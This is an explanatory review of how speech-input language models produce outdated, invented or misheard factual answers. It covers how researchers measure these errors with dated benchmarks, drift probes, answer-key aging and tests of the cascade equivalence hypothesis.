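# Outdated and hallucinated facts in large audio-language models: how they are measured and why they matter for spoken assistants

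## How speech-input models answer factual questions

A large audio-language model (LALM) is a language model that takes sound, including speech, as direct input. A person can ask it a question aloud and get an answer in text, speech or both. Some papers call these models "speech LLMs" (large language models). Developers can train a LALM from scratch or add audio input to an existing text model, according to *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (Yang, Ho and Lee, 2025), a survey of the tests for such models.

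Voice systems of this and older kinds are now widely used. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), although that figure includes people who only dictate text. Some people ask factual questions, such as who holds an office or how many people live in a city. The answers are sometimes false, and researchers try to measure how often with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with stored correct answers. Whether a benchmark reveals a given error depends a good deal on how the system produces its answer.

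### From spoken question to spoken answer

Suppose that someone asks a phone, "Who is the prime minister of Slovenia?"

In a cascade, three separate systems handle the question in turn: automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes it, a text language model generates an answer from the transcript, and text-to-speech (TTS) software reads the answer aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI now lists its drawbacks as slow, stilted responses and information lost between the models. Much of what a transcript loses is tone, emphasis and timing, which hardly matter for a question about a prime minister, but a wrong word can change the question itself. If the ASR software writes "Slovakia" when the user named another country, the text model receives a sensible question about the wrong country and has no recording to check it against.

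One advantage of a cascade is that its intermediate outputs, such as the transcript, make errors easier to locate, provided that someone can inspect them (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Voice Agents*). An engineer who finds "Slovakia" in the transcript when the speaker named another country knows that speech recognition failed.

A LALM does away with the transcript as a required step. It typically has three parts:

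- The audio encoder turns sound into internal representations, which are long lists of numbers.
- The connector, or adapter, converts those numbers into the format that the language model uses for words.
- The backbone is the text language model on which developers built the LALM, and it works out the answer.

*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how a LALM from the Chinese company Alibaba processes a spoken question. The system first converts the recording into a spectrogram, which measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The audio encoder compresses this sixteenfold, so each frame covers about 160 milliseconds of sound and a five-second question becomes roughly thirty frames. A component called the Thinker writes a text answer from these frames. A second component, the Talker, uses that text and some of the Thinker's internal representations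 to generate codes for speech, which a final component turns into a sound wave. By the team's theoretical estimate, the first sound can come out 435 milliseconds after the input in the larger version of the model and 235 milliseconds in the smaller one. Even in this integrated design, a written answer exists before the spoken one, and the two can differ.

The order of training also matters for facts. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026) describes a speech model built from a text model, so its language model had learned many facts from writing before it processed any speech. The team first trained only the connector between the audio encoder and the language model, on 3 billion tokens of speech recognition data (a token is a word, a fragment of a word or a short unit of sound). They then trained the model more broadly, on 2.2 trillion tokens of mixed text and audio.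 They describe the encoder as handling the acoustics and the language model as handling the meaning.

Most LALMs are turn-taking models, which wait for the user to stop speaking before they answer. Full-duplex models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Live, listen and speak at the same time. A user who hears the answer going wrong can interrupt with "No, Slovenia", and the model can change its answer mid-sentence. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *D2* that full-duplex models often lag behind turn-taking ones in general capabilities. Their method tries to close this gap by converting a capable turn-taking model into a full-duplex one.

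### Recall and lookup

The language model in a speech-input system recalls a fact by producing a probable continuation of its input, not by looking the fact up in a stored list. During training, the model processes enormous amounts of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. If many sentences in the training data give a certain name for Slovenia's prime minister, these adjustments make that name a more probable continuation whenever the subject comes up.

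Researchers often write a stored fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (*s*, *r*, *o*). Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the example (Metropolitan France, capital, Paris) in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*. They play the model a recording *x* of the words "Metropolitan France's capital," along with a written instruction *y* to complete the phrase, and measure the probability *P*(*o* | *x*, *y*) that the model assigns to "Paris". A higher probability means the model holds the fact more strongly, and the model can assign some probability to two different names for the same subject and relation. The triple doesn't include a date, so (Slovenia, prime minister, Robert Golob) doesn't show when the fact was true.

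A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no information. Later events do not change the model's weights, so it can keep giving outdated answers. Developers can train the model further on newer material, but Chung and colleagues describe this as expensive and often infeasible at scale. They also study a cheaper method, model editing, which changes a small subset of the weights to update the model's answer about a particular fact.

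The main alternative is to look the fact up at answer time. The system queries a search engine or database and adds the text it finds to the model's input, and the model answers from that text. Qwen3.5-Omni can search the web this way. Lookup can supply facts from long after the knowledge cutoff, but it adds storage and running costs, and the model still has to use the retrieved text properly. Lookup also doesn't correct a misrecognized question. If a user asks for the prime minister of Slovenia and the model misrecognizes the country as Slovakia, the search will return a current, well-sourced answer about the wrong country.

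### Four false answers to one question

Janez Janša took over from Robert Golob as prime minister of Slovenia on 4 June 2026, according to GOV.SI's *Handover of duties between Prime Minister Janez Janša and Dr. Robert Golob* (2026). He still held the office in early December, when the Slovenian news site 24ur.com covered his government's first six months in *Vrtovec* (2026). An assistant asked in December 2026 who the prime minister of Slovenia is should therefore answer Janez Janša, and it can get this wrong in at least four ways.

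When asked who the prime minister of Slovenia is, a speech-input model can answer "Robert Golob", which is outdated: it was once true but no longer is. A model with a knowledge cutoff in 2025 will tend to give this answer unless it looks up the current one, and the listener may not be able to tell from the delivery that it is wrong. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models produce outdated answers as fluently and confidently as correct ones.

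A speech-input model asked who leads Slovenia's government can name a politician who has never held the post, or a person who does not exist. Either answer is a hallucinated fact, a claim stated as true that has no support and was never true. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* shows why it matters to distinguish hallucinated facts from outdated ones, using the example of a model with training data from 2022 that is asked in 2025 who runs a company. The model may repeat the former chief executive's name, which is outdated, or make up a name. Fresher data would fix the first error but may not fix the second.

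A speech-input model makes a mishearing error when it gives a false answer because it mistook the question for a different one. For example, it might answer "Robert Fico" to a question about another country's prime minister if it mishears the country's name as "Slovakia". Fico was Slovakia's prime minister as of May 2026, according to *Faster* (2026) from the Warsaw research institute OSW. Names are easy to mishear. For *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), researchers voiced almost 1,000 short factual prompts with text-to-speech software and checked the recordings with a small speech recognition model. The word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the original, was 19%. The researchers considered this a good result, given how hard proper nouns are to transcribe. A larger recognizer would probably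 do better, but the answer to a factual question usually depends on the proper noun.

Finally, the model can write "Janez Janša" but garble the name when it speaks the answer. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* lists skipped words, incorrect pronunciations and ambiguous readings of numbers as known faults of speech generated in real time, and describes a technique for reducing them. A listener may notice a garbled surname and ask again, but a garbled number can sound like another plausible number.

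The answer alone does not always show whether the model misheard the question or relied on an outdated fact. Golob and Fico are both called Robert, so a listener who catches only the first name cannot tell which error occurred. A correct answer can also come from old information. Janša was also prime minister from March 2020 to June 2022, so a model with training data that stopped in 2021 would give the correct answer today, "Janez Janša", because a fact that had become outdated is true again.

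### How a standard test works

Most tests of spoken factual accuracy take their questions from an established text benchmark, such as the trivia collection TriviaQA or the exam-style MMLU, and score the model against that benchmark's answer key. *Voxtral* (2025), which introduces a speech model of the same name, describes preparing spoken versions of such benchmarks by leaving out items that nobody could naturally read aloud, such as tables and figures, and rewriting others to spell out digits and expand acronyms.

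Questions whose answers change over time may also be removed at this stage. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for voice assistants. While reviewing one of its question sets, its creators noticed items such as "How many people live in Dallas?", which need up-to-date information. They put the questions to three leading text models of the time and kept only those that at least one model answered correctly. This is a reasonable way to be fair to models that cannot search, but it also removes many of the questions that would reveal outdated answers. The answer key for the remaining questions can also become outdated. For example, a key from 2025 would list "Robert Golob" as a correct answer.

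Researchers then convert the written questions to speech. For most of VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text in a form suited to speech, fed the result to Google's TTS service, checked the recordings by hand and kept them under 30 seconds. Other groups use different voices. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) argues that this makes it unfair to compare scores from different test sets, since each model may have been tested with a different synthetic voice. Chen and colleagues found that model rankings stayed similar when they changed the TTS system, which suggests that rankings depend less on the choice of voice than scores do.

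Many tests score only the model's text output, partly because not every model can speak. Researchers who score the speech usually transcribe it first. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) used the ASR model Whisper to transcribe each spoken answer for scoring. Transcription errors can therefore count against the model. *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (2026) reports separate scores for text and spoken answers to the same questions, which gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost between the written answer and the scored speech.

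Multiple-choice answers are simple to score because a short program can pick out the chosen letter. Free-form answers are harder because "Janša", "Janez Janša" and "It's Mr. Janša, since June" should all count as correct. Researchers therefore often use a judge model, a language model that reads the question and decides whether the tested model's answer agrees with the correct answer it has been given.

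The choice of scorer can change which model ranks higher. Chen and colleagues scored one set of factual questions with a GPT model as judge and with an automatic answer-matching tool called PANDA. On typed questions, GPT-4o scored 94% with the judge and 63% with PANDA, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 75% with the judge and 78% with PANDA. The rankings differed even though, according to the researchers, both methods track human judgments closely.

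The modality gap is the drop in a model's accuracy when the same questions are spoken instead of typed. In the same 2024 tests, with the GPT judge, a cascade built on Llama fell from 75% to 69%, while LLaMA-Omni, a LALM with the same Llama model as its backbone, fell from 60% to 39%. Both systems are old by now, but testing both forms shows that only part of LLaMA-Omni's deficit on spoken questions came from the speech, since it was already behind on typed ones.

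A single accuracy score is much less informative because it counts Golob, Fico and an invented name all as wrong. If the test scores only text, it also counts an answer as right when the text is correct but the speech is garbled.

Researchers disagree about which of these errors deserve the most attention and what causes them. Some blame the text model, and *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) supports this view with its finding that current speech LLMs amount to expensive cascades in most deployed uses. Others blame the speech input, because the same model can answer a question correctly when it is typed but fail when it is spoken. A third group would count unsupported claims, because they think a confident invention does more harm than an ordinary wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Still others would test the whole assistant, including search, because that is what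 people use.

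## Telling an outdated answer from an invented one

All four groups need to know why an answer was wrong, which a plain accuracy score does not show. Researchers who work with typed questions can separate outdated answers from invented ones fairly simply, by checking each wrong answer against a dated list of everyone who has held the post asked about.

### Matching wrong answers to past holders

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* takes its lists from Wikidata, a public database that gives start and end dates for many posts. The researchers chose 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organization, or owns a company or other entity. They turned these into 3,511 questions, each about one year between 2010 and 2026, and kept only years with a single holder throughout. They put the questions to six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and knowledge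 cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

For each fact, the researchers compared the holder at the model's cutoff with the holder in April 2026, the date of their copy of Wikidata. If the two differ, the fact has "drifted" for that model. A wrong answer about a drifted fact falls into one of three classes:

- Stale recall names someone who had already left the post before the model's cutoff.
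- Obsolete current names the person who held the post at the cutoff.
- Confabulation matches nobody on the list.

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2, a Meta model with a cutoff of September 2022, answered "Tuchel" when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. The correct answer was Luis Enrique. Thomas Tuchel left in December 2020, well before the cutoff, so this is stale recall. "Galtier" would have counted as "obsolete current", because Christophe Galtier was the coach in September 2022. "Arsène Wenger" would have been a confabulation, because Wenger never coached the club.

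The same names are classified differently for a model with a later cutoff. Luis Enrique took over in July 2023, so the fact has not drifted for a model with a June 2024 cutoff. The paper calls a correct answer about such a fact "stable correct" and the name of an earlier holder an "anachronism".

| Answer to "Who coaches PSG in 2026?" | Cutoff September 2022 | Cutoff June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Luis Enrique (since 2023) | Correct, although the fact has drifted | Stable correct |
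| Christophe Galtier (2022–2023) | Obsolete current | Anachronism |
| Thomas Tuchel (2018–2020) | Stale recall | Anachronism |
| Arsène Wenger (never) | Confabulation | Invented answer about an unchanged fact |

An answer that was correct when the training data ended needs a different fix from one that was already out of date by then. Llama 2's training data ends in September 2022, before Luis Enrique became coach of Paris Saint-Germain, so "Galtier" was the most recent name it could have given from memory. "Tuchel" is a worse answer because he had left almost two years before the data ended. Newer data would fix the first error, but the second suggests a problem with how the model stores or retrieves what it was trained on.

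In these tests, all six models gave more confabulations than outdated answers of both classes combined. On drifted facts, Llama 2 gave 190 stale recall answers, 165 obsolete current answers and 864 confabulations, so only about 29% of these errors had ever been true. The share was 48% for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. These models are small, however, and larger ones may well invent less. Some of the questions are also obscure, such as who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva.

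The confabulation counts are also probably somewhat too high. The researchers warn that an answer can fail to match because the list has a gap or the software does not recognize a variant of a name. Speech would make this worse. If a model says "Galtier" aloud and the transcription software writes "Gaultier", the answer may match nobody on the list and be counted as invented.

### Whether an outdated answer is a hallucination

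Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, argue that an outdated answer is not a hallucination. They judge factuality against the world, but hallucination against the model's training data and input. In their example, a model with a training cutoff of September 2023 says the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. That has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination.

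A true answer can also be a hallucination. Suppose a user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

By this definition, "Tuchel" and "Galtier" are factual errors but not hallucinations. "Wenger" is probably a hallucination, but it is hard to be certain because Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as hallucinated if any of the training data supports it, and a stray rumor on a football site might be enough. Few outsiders can search a model's training data, so a dated list of who has held the post is a practical substitute.

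How developers should fix a wrong answer depends on whether it is outdated or invented. Bang and colleagues point out that a model that declines to answer when uncertain will hallucinate less, but it will not have any more facts. Giving the model new information, for instance through search, can correct an outdated answer.

Mishearing errors are harder to classify. If a user asks who the prime minister of Slovenia is and the model answers "Robert Fico", the answer agrees with the training data about Slovakia but not with the question. Bang and colleagues use the term "intrinsic hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input, which seems the closest fit, although their examples are all written. The Wikidata method would class "Fico" as a confabulation, since he has never held that office. A speech test that used the method unchanged would therefore count some answers to misheard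 questions as inventions.

### Signs of drift inside the model

The dated list works only for facts that someone has already looked up. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* also tests whether drift in a fact can be detected from the model's internal state. The researchers recorded the hidden state *h*, a long list of numbers inside the network, as the model produced the first word of its answer. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of drift, σ(*w*·*h* + *b*).

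They trained the probe on 80% of the facts and tested it on the rest, so that it could not succeed by memorizing particular facts. They used only questions about years after the model's cutoff, because otherwise the year in the question would have been a strong clue.

AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random drifted question higher than a random undrifted one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The probe's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.93 on the six models, while methods based on confidence, consistency or correctness averaged 0.49 to 0.56. A separate probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. The 0.89, for Qwen, is quite uncertain because that model produced only 18 cases of stale recall.

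The probe appears to learn more than which posts change hands often. The researchers compared it with a formula that uses only how often each post changed hands before the cutoff and the time since the cutoff. The formula scored 0.71, and the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions. They also gave identical questions to pairs of models, choosing facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the signal depends on the particular model, though it does not show which part of training produces it. The experiments used typed questions, and the method requires access to a model's internals, which users of commercial voice assistants do not have.

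A model sometimes gives an outdated answer even though it can produce the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, compared plain questions of the form "Who is the chairperson of…?" with dated ones that began "As of 2023, who was…?". For 4% to 10% of the facts for which their four models could produce the newer name, the models favored the old name when asked the plain question and the newer name when asked the dated one. A short date prefix recovered the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases.

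People who talk to an assistant probably don't often start a question with "As of December 2026", so a benchmark with carefully dated questions could make a model look more up to date than it is in conversation.

### Answer keys go out of date too

The methods above assume that the researchers have the correct answer, but benchmark keys also age. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five popular text benchmarks against current information as of 19 July 2025. They picked out the time-sensitive questions, used an automated search to find the current answers and put the questions to eight models. This gave them three answers to compare for each question: the key's answer *y*, the model's answer *ŷ* and the current answer *y\**. They defined three measures, each calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

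- The Dataset Drift Score is the share of questions for which *y* ≠ *y\**, meaning that the key is out of date.
- The Evaluation Misleading Rate is the share for which *ŷ* = *y\** but *ŷ* ≠ *y*, meaning that the model gives the current answer and loses the point.
- The Temporal Alignment Gap is the share for which *ŷ* = *y\** minus the share for which *ŷ* = *y*, or accuracy against the world minus accuracy against the key.

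Suppose someone writes a benchmark with four time-sensitive questions in late 2022 and runs it in December 2026. The answer key gives Robert Golob as Slovenia's prime minister, and the model answers "Janez Janša", which is correct but scores zero. The key gives China as the most populous country, and the model answers "China", which scores a point even though India has since overtaken it. The key's other two answers are still correct, and the model gets one of those questions right and one wrong.

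The Dataset Drift Score is 2/4, or 50%, and the Evaluation Misleading Rate is 1/4, or 25%. The model's accuracy is 50% against both the answer key and current facts, so the Temporal Alignment Gap is zero, even though the benchmark scored half the questions incorrectly. In general, the gap equals the Evaluation Misleading Rate minus the share of all answers that are false but match an outdated key. The gap can therefore be near zero even when there are many scoring errors, because they cancel out.

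| Benchmark | Dataset Drift Score | Evaluation Misleading Rate, lowest to highest of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 28% | 11–22% |

GPT-4o mini had the highest Evaluation Misleading Rate on four of the five benchmarks. An outdated answer key can mark more correct answers wrong when a model has more recent knowledge, so old keys can understate progress. The Temporal Alignment Gap was positive in 70% of cases, meaning that the models' answers usually matched current facts better than they matched the key. The exceptions included BoolQ when models also received the passage that accompanies each question. Adding the passages moved Qwen 2.5 7B's gap from about +3 to −12 percentage points, apparently because the model drew outdated answers from the old text.

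The drift figures cover only time-sensitive answers, so TriviaQA's 37% is not a share of all its answers. The automated search also made mistakes. In a manual check of 105 answers, about 90% accurately reflected the evidence it had found. BoolQ's 64% looks particularly doubtful because the dataset consists of yes/no questions, so the figure would mean that most of its time-sensitive answers had reversed since 2019. Some of that drift is probably error in the search or the comparison.

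Speech benchmarks have the same problem when they convert old questions to speech but keep the original answer keys. The test suite in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* includes 1,000 spoken questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Web Questions, another older text benchmark. *VITA-Audio* (2025) also reports results on spoken questions from both. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the spoken questions now have outdated keys. Much of TriviaQA concerns settled facts, so the effect on a total score may be modest. Outdated keys should affect comparisons between older and newer models more than they affect the modality gap, because typed and spoken answers are scored against the same key.

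### Deciding which answers need checking

One solution is to remove questions whose answers can change, as VoiceBench partly did. *Shared Doubt* (2026) used a language model to flag such questions in a multilingual benchmark, because the stored answers might no longer be reliable. Its instructions give "who is the prime minister of japan" as one example. Removing these questions makes the remaining scores more trustworthy but leaves outdated answers unmeasured.

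Another solution is to keep the questions and update the answer key. *OKBench* (2025) describes this practice for FreshQA, a text benchmark of about 600 questions with changing answers. Even then, the answers gradually enter the training data of newer models. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without search, answered 74% of FreshQA correctly but only 21% of a new set of questions based on recent news. A test of outdated answers therefore has to include facts that changed after the tested model's training cutoff.

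*How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) offers a guide to how often an answer key needs checking. Its dataset, RecencyQA, sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. The chemical symbol for gold will not change, while the US president typically changes every few years. For 1,121 of the questions, the rate of change varies, as with the leader of the Olympic medal table, which can change within hours during the Games but stays the same between them.

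A benchmark's maintainers could use these classes only as a rough guide for scheduling checks. A language model assigned the classes, and human annotators chose the same class for 76% of a sample of 240 questions. The classes also describe a typical interval, so maintainers could not have used them to predict in May 2026 that an answer key naming Golob would be outdated within weeks.

Voice assistants face a similar decision whenever they choose whether to search. Piryani and colleagues tested six models, and the best one picked the right class for 52% of questions and either the right class or a neighboring one for 79%. When given two contexts that called for different classes, that model got both right at most 15% of the time.

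### What a dated speech test would have to record

No published speech benchmark appears to pair spoken questions with a dated history of their answers. *Stream RAG* (Arora, Khan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest with AudioCRAG, a spoken version of the text benchmark CRAG. It has 1,862 questions in synthetic speech and 618 recorded by people. The instructions include the time each question was asked, so the correct answer to a question about a current share price stays fixed.

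AudioCRAG sorts answers into accurate, missing and hallucinated, and counts every wrong answer as hallucinated, so it does not separate outdated answers from other errors. When Kimi-Audio, a Chinese speech model, answered aloud without looking anything up, 17% of its answers were accurate, 13% were missing and 70% were hallucinated. Some of that 70% may once have been true, and some may be correct answers to misheard questions.

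The synthetic set also leaves out many of the questions a model is likely to mishear. Arora and colleagues removed every recording that had poor audio quality or that the speech recognizer Whisper did not transcribe perfectly, which cut the set from 2,706 to 1,862. The remaining recordings are clear, but a test of mishearing should keep the difficult ones and label them.

Other speech tests cover parts of the problem. *Enhancing Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Modeling with End-to-End Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses spoken Chinese questions based on 2024 news, all in one synthetic voice. WebSearch1K, described in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), checks whether a voice model decides to search and what it searches for, but not its final answer. WearVox includes both search-based and memory-based questions, according to *JOVE ICE* (2026). It also uses real human speech, which *Evaluating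 Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) found in only 5 of 21 benchmarks that test whether voice agents achieve the right outcome. Chung and colleagues built an audio benchmark for editing stored facts, not for finding the outdated ones.

To distinguish the kinds of false answer, a dated speech test would have to record at least the following for each question:

- the date of the test and any date given to the model
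- every holder of the post, with start and end dates
- the model's knowledge cutoff
- what the model heard, as far as anyone can establish it
- the written answer, the spoken answer and any text that a search returned, since a search can also fetch an old page

Telling a model the date may not be enough to make it answer for that date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told models what year it was. When asked for the current year, the models gave the stated year 95% of the time. The researchers also checked which year the models' grammar implied, by seeing whether they continued phrases such as "In 2025 there" with a past verb or with a present or future one. By this measure, the instruction worked only 2% of the time. A speech test should therefore run the same questions with and without a stated date.

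The grammar measure can also estimate an unpublished cutoff. Across 13 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, its estimates were off by about ten months on average. An error of that size could change how an answer is classified. For example, Mauricio Pochettino coached PSG until July 2022, so "Pochettino" is stale recall for a model with a September 2022 cutoff but obsolete current for one with a June 2022 cutoff.

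The hardest item to record is which words the model recognized, because a LALM can answer without producing a transcript. Researchers could ask it to repeat the question, but the reply would be a separate output and might not reflect what led to the original answer.

Comparing different forms of the same question is more reliable. *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of 2,001 spoken questions in the Indian language Telugu, presents each question as the original audio, a speech recognition transcript and the exact text. If a model answers "Golob" when the Slovenia question is typed and "Fico" when it is spoken, the speech input is the likely cause of the difference. Researchers would need to repeat each version several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance.

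Evaluators could also keep lists of past and present officeholders for countries whose names sound alike. Robert Fico is on the list of Slovakia's prime ministers, so if a model named him when asked about Slovenia's, that would suggest it misheard the question. If it gave a name on neither list in reply to both the typed and the spoken question, that would suggest it invented the name. Some answers would combine a mishearing with an outdated fact, such as the name of a former Slovak prime minister in reply to a question about Slovenia's current one.

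Such a test would need many questions. Qwen 2.5 7B gave only 37 outdated answers to the 3,511 typed questions in the Wikidata study. At that rate, 618 questions, the number of human recordings in AudioCRAG, would yield six or seven outdated answers, too few to compare models. Researchers would have to record thousands of questions or deliberately choose facts that changed around each model's cutoff.

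## The view that spoken factual errors come from the text model

A correct transcript of "Who is the prime minister of Slovenia?" contains everything that affects the answer, so a text model given the transcript is at no disadvantage compared with a LALM given the recording. If the LALM is built on that text model, both systems rely on the same stored facts. If those facts are out of date, both should answer "Robert Golob".

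Billa turned this reasoning into a testable claim, the cascade equivalence hypothesis. When a transcript is enough to answer a question, a LALM and a cascade with the same backbone should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. If so, tests with typed questions would predict most of a voice assistant's factual errors, and developers would reduce those errors mainly by improving or updating the text model.

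### What a transcript leaves out

Billa states the hypothesis in terms of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *A* be the recording, *T* the transcript and *Y* the correct answer. The acoustic surplus is the information about the answer that the recording carries and the transcript does not:

Δ*I* = *I*(*A*; *Y*) − *I*(*T*; *Y*)

A recording carries at least as much information about the correct response as its transcript does, because the recognizer produces the transcript from the recording alone. The recording adds a lot for sarcasm, since "great job" can be praise or an insult depending on the tone. It should add almost nothing for a factual question.

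Billa points out that how close depends on the recognizer as well as the question. When the recognizer gets the country's name wrong, the recording contains information that the transcript has lost, and a LALM could in principle do better. The formula also describes only what information is available. Two systems can receive the same information in different forms and one can still fail to use it, so the hypothesis needs experimental evidence.

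### Comparing systems answer by answer

If a LALM and a cascade have different text models, their answers may differ because of the text models rather than the audio. Billa controls for this with matched-backbone testing, which pairs Whisper with the same text model as the LALM. The matched cascades used Llama 3.1 8B for the open speech model Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had no matched cascade because outsiders can use it only through an API.

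Three of the tests were classification tasks that should be solvable from the words alone. The task in AG News is to choose the topic of a news story from four options, and in SST-2 it is to decide whether a sentence is positive or negative. CommonsenseQA consists of five-option questions about everyday knowledge. Billa voiced all of them with text-to-speech software.

Average accuracy is a poor test of the hypothesis, because two systems can each get 80% of the questions right and fail on different ones. Billa therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two systems give the same answer after correcting for chance:

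κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which the systems agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose a LALM and a cascade answer 100 yes/no questions. The LALM answers "yes" to 60 and the cascade to 50, and they agree on 80. If their answers were unrelated, both would answer "yes" 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and "no" 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5), so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

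Ultravox and its matched cascade had a kappa of 0.93 on AG News, 0.78 on CommonsenseQA and 0.75 on SST-2. Two cascades with the same text model but different sizes of Whisper had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98. So on news topics, Ultravox agreed with its cascade about as closely as the two cascades agreed with each other, but on the other two tasks it agreed less. Matching the text model increased agreement on CommonsenseQA, where Ultravox's kappa was 0.65 with a cascade that used a different text model, Qwen2.5-7B.

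Billa also looked at conditional error overlap, which is how often the two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On AG News, Ultravox and its cascade chose the same wrong label in 96% of their joint errors. Random errors would match about a third of the time, since each story has three wrong labels. On CommonsenseQA, the overlap was 85%, compared with 25% by chance.

The transcription was correct in 81% of the errors the two systems shared on AG News, so mishearing cannot explain those errors. For example, both systems classified a story about a partnership between Cisco and Microsoft as business instead of technology. Other shared errors did begin with the audio. In a question about a mountie at a subway, both systems recognized "mountie" as "Amante", missed the clue that pointed to Canada and answered New York instead of Toronto.

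Qwen2-Audio's results differed. Its kappa with its matched cascade ranged from 0.54 to 0.85, and on SST-2 matching the backbone lowered kappa from 0.62 to 0.54. Billa concludes that this model processes sentiment differently from a cascade. Cascade equivalence therefore seems to hold for only some LALM designs.

### Signs of a transcript inside the model

If a LALM works like a cascade, something like a transcript should form inside it. Billa looked for one with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate states to show which words they would produce. In layer 31 of Ultravox, 34% of the words obtained this way appeared in the true transcript. For Qwen2-Audio, the highest share was 23%. For a recording that mentioned the "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the text from Ultravox included "the House of Commons in July", which has the right institution but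 the wrong date.

Billa then gave the text recovered from Ultravox to a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The copy's answers agreed closely with Ultravox's on AG News (kappa 0.94) but much less on CommonsenseQA (kappa 0.25). A keyword such as "football" is enough to identify a topic, but the answer to a factual question can depend on a single name.

A second technique, concept erasure, tests whether the model needs this internal text. Billa removed the components of the internal states that best predicted the words of the question. Accuracy fell to almost zero for both models on every task, whereas removing an equal number of random components lowered Ultravox's accuracy on AG News by only 4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models depend on text-like representations, but the drop may overstate this dependence. Guessing alone would score about 25% on AG News, so the models had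 probably stopped giving usable answers. Billa also applied the erasure while the models were writing their answers, so it may have damaged their writing as well as their processing of the question.

Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026) provide independent support in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*. They studied models trained on sequences that mix speech and text, but not trained to transcribe. In one of these models, the logit lens placed the correct word among the ten most likely at some layer for 62% of spoken words. When the prompt was "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" appeared in the intermediate layers. Model variants with more of this implicit transcription also did better on a set of 282 simple spoken facts, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Sternberg and colleagues caution that the correlation does not show that implicit transcription causes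 better recall.

### Performance in background noise

Noise can ruin the transcript that a cascade relies on, which could give LALMs an advantage. Billa mixed the recordings with babble (many people talking at once). At 0 decibels (dB), where the speech and the babble are equally loud, the cascade of Whisper-large and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points across the classification tasks. The LALMs lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA. On SST-2, Gemini went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade in clean conditions to 5.6 points behind it at 0 dB.

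These results support using cascades in practice, but they also count against strict equivalence between cascades and LALMs. If the text model were the only source of errors, noise would affect both kinds of system equally. Billa attributes the difference to Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio and copes better with noise. If so, some of the errors a LALM makes in a noisy kitchen come from its audio encoder.

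Jung and Choi (2026) found the opposite for Korean in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*. They used 1,500 spoken questions, each with a written passage. Qwen2.5-Omni, a LALM, gave exactly the right answer to 76% of the clean questions, compared with 72% for a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. At −10 dB, where the noise is much louder than the speech, the scores were 56% and 46%.

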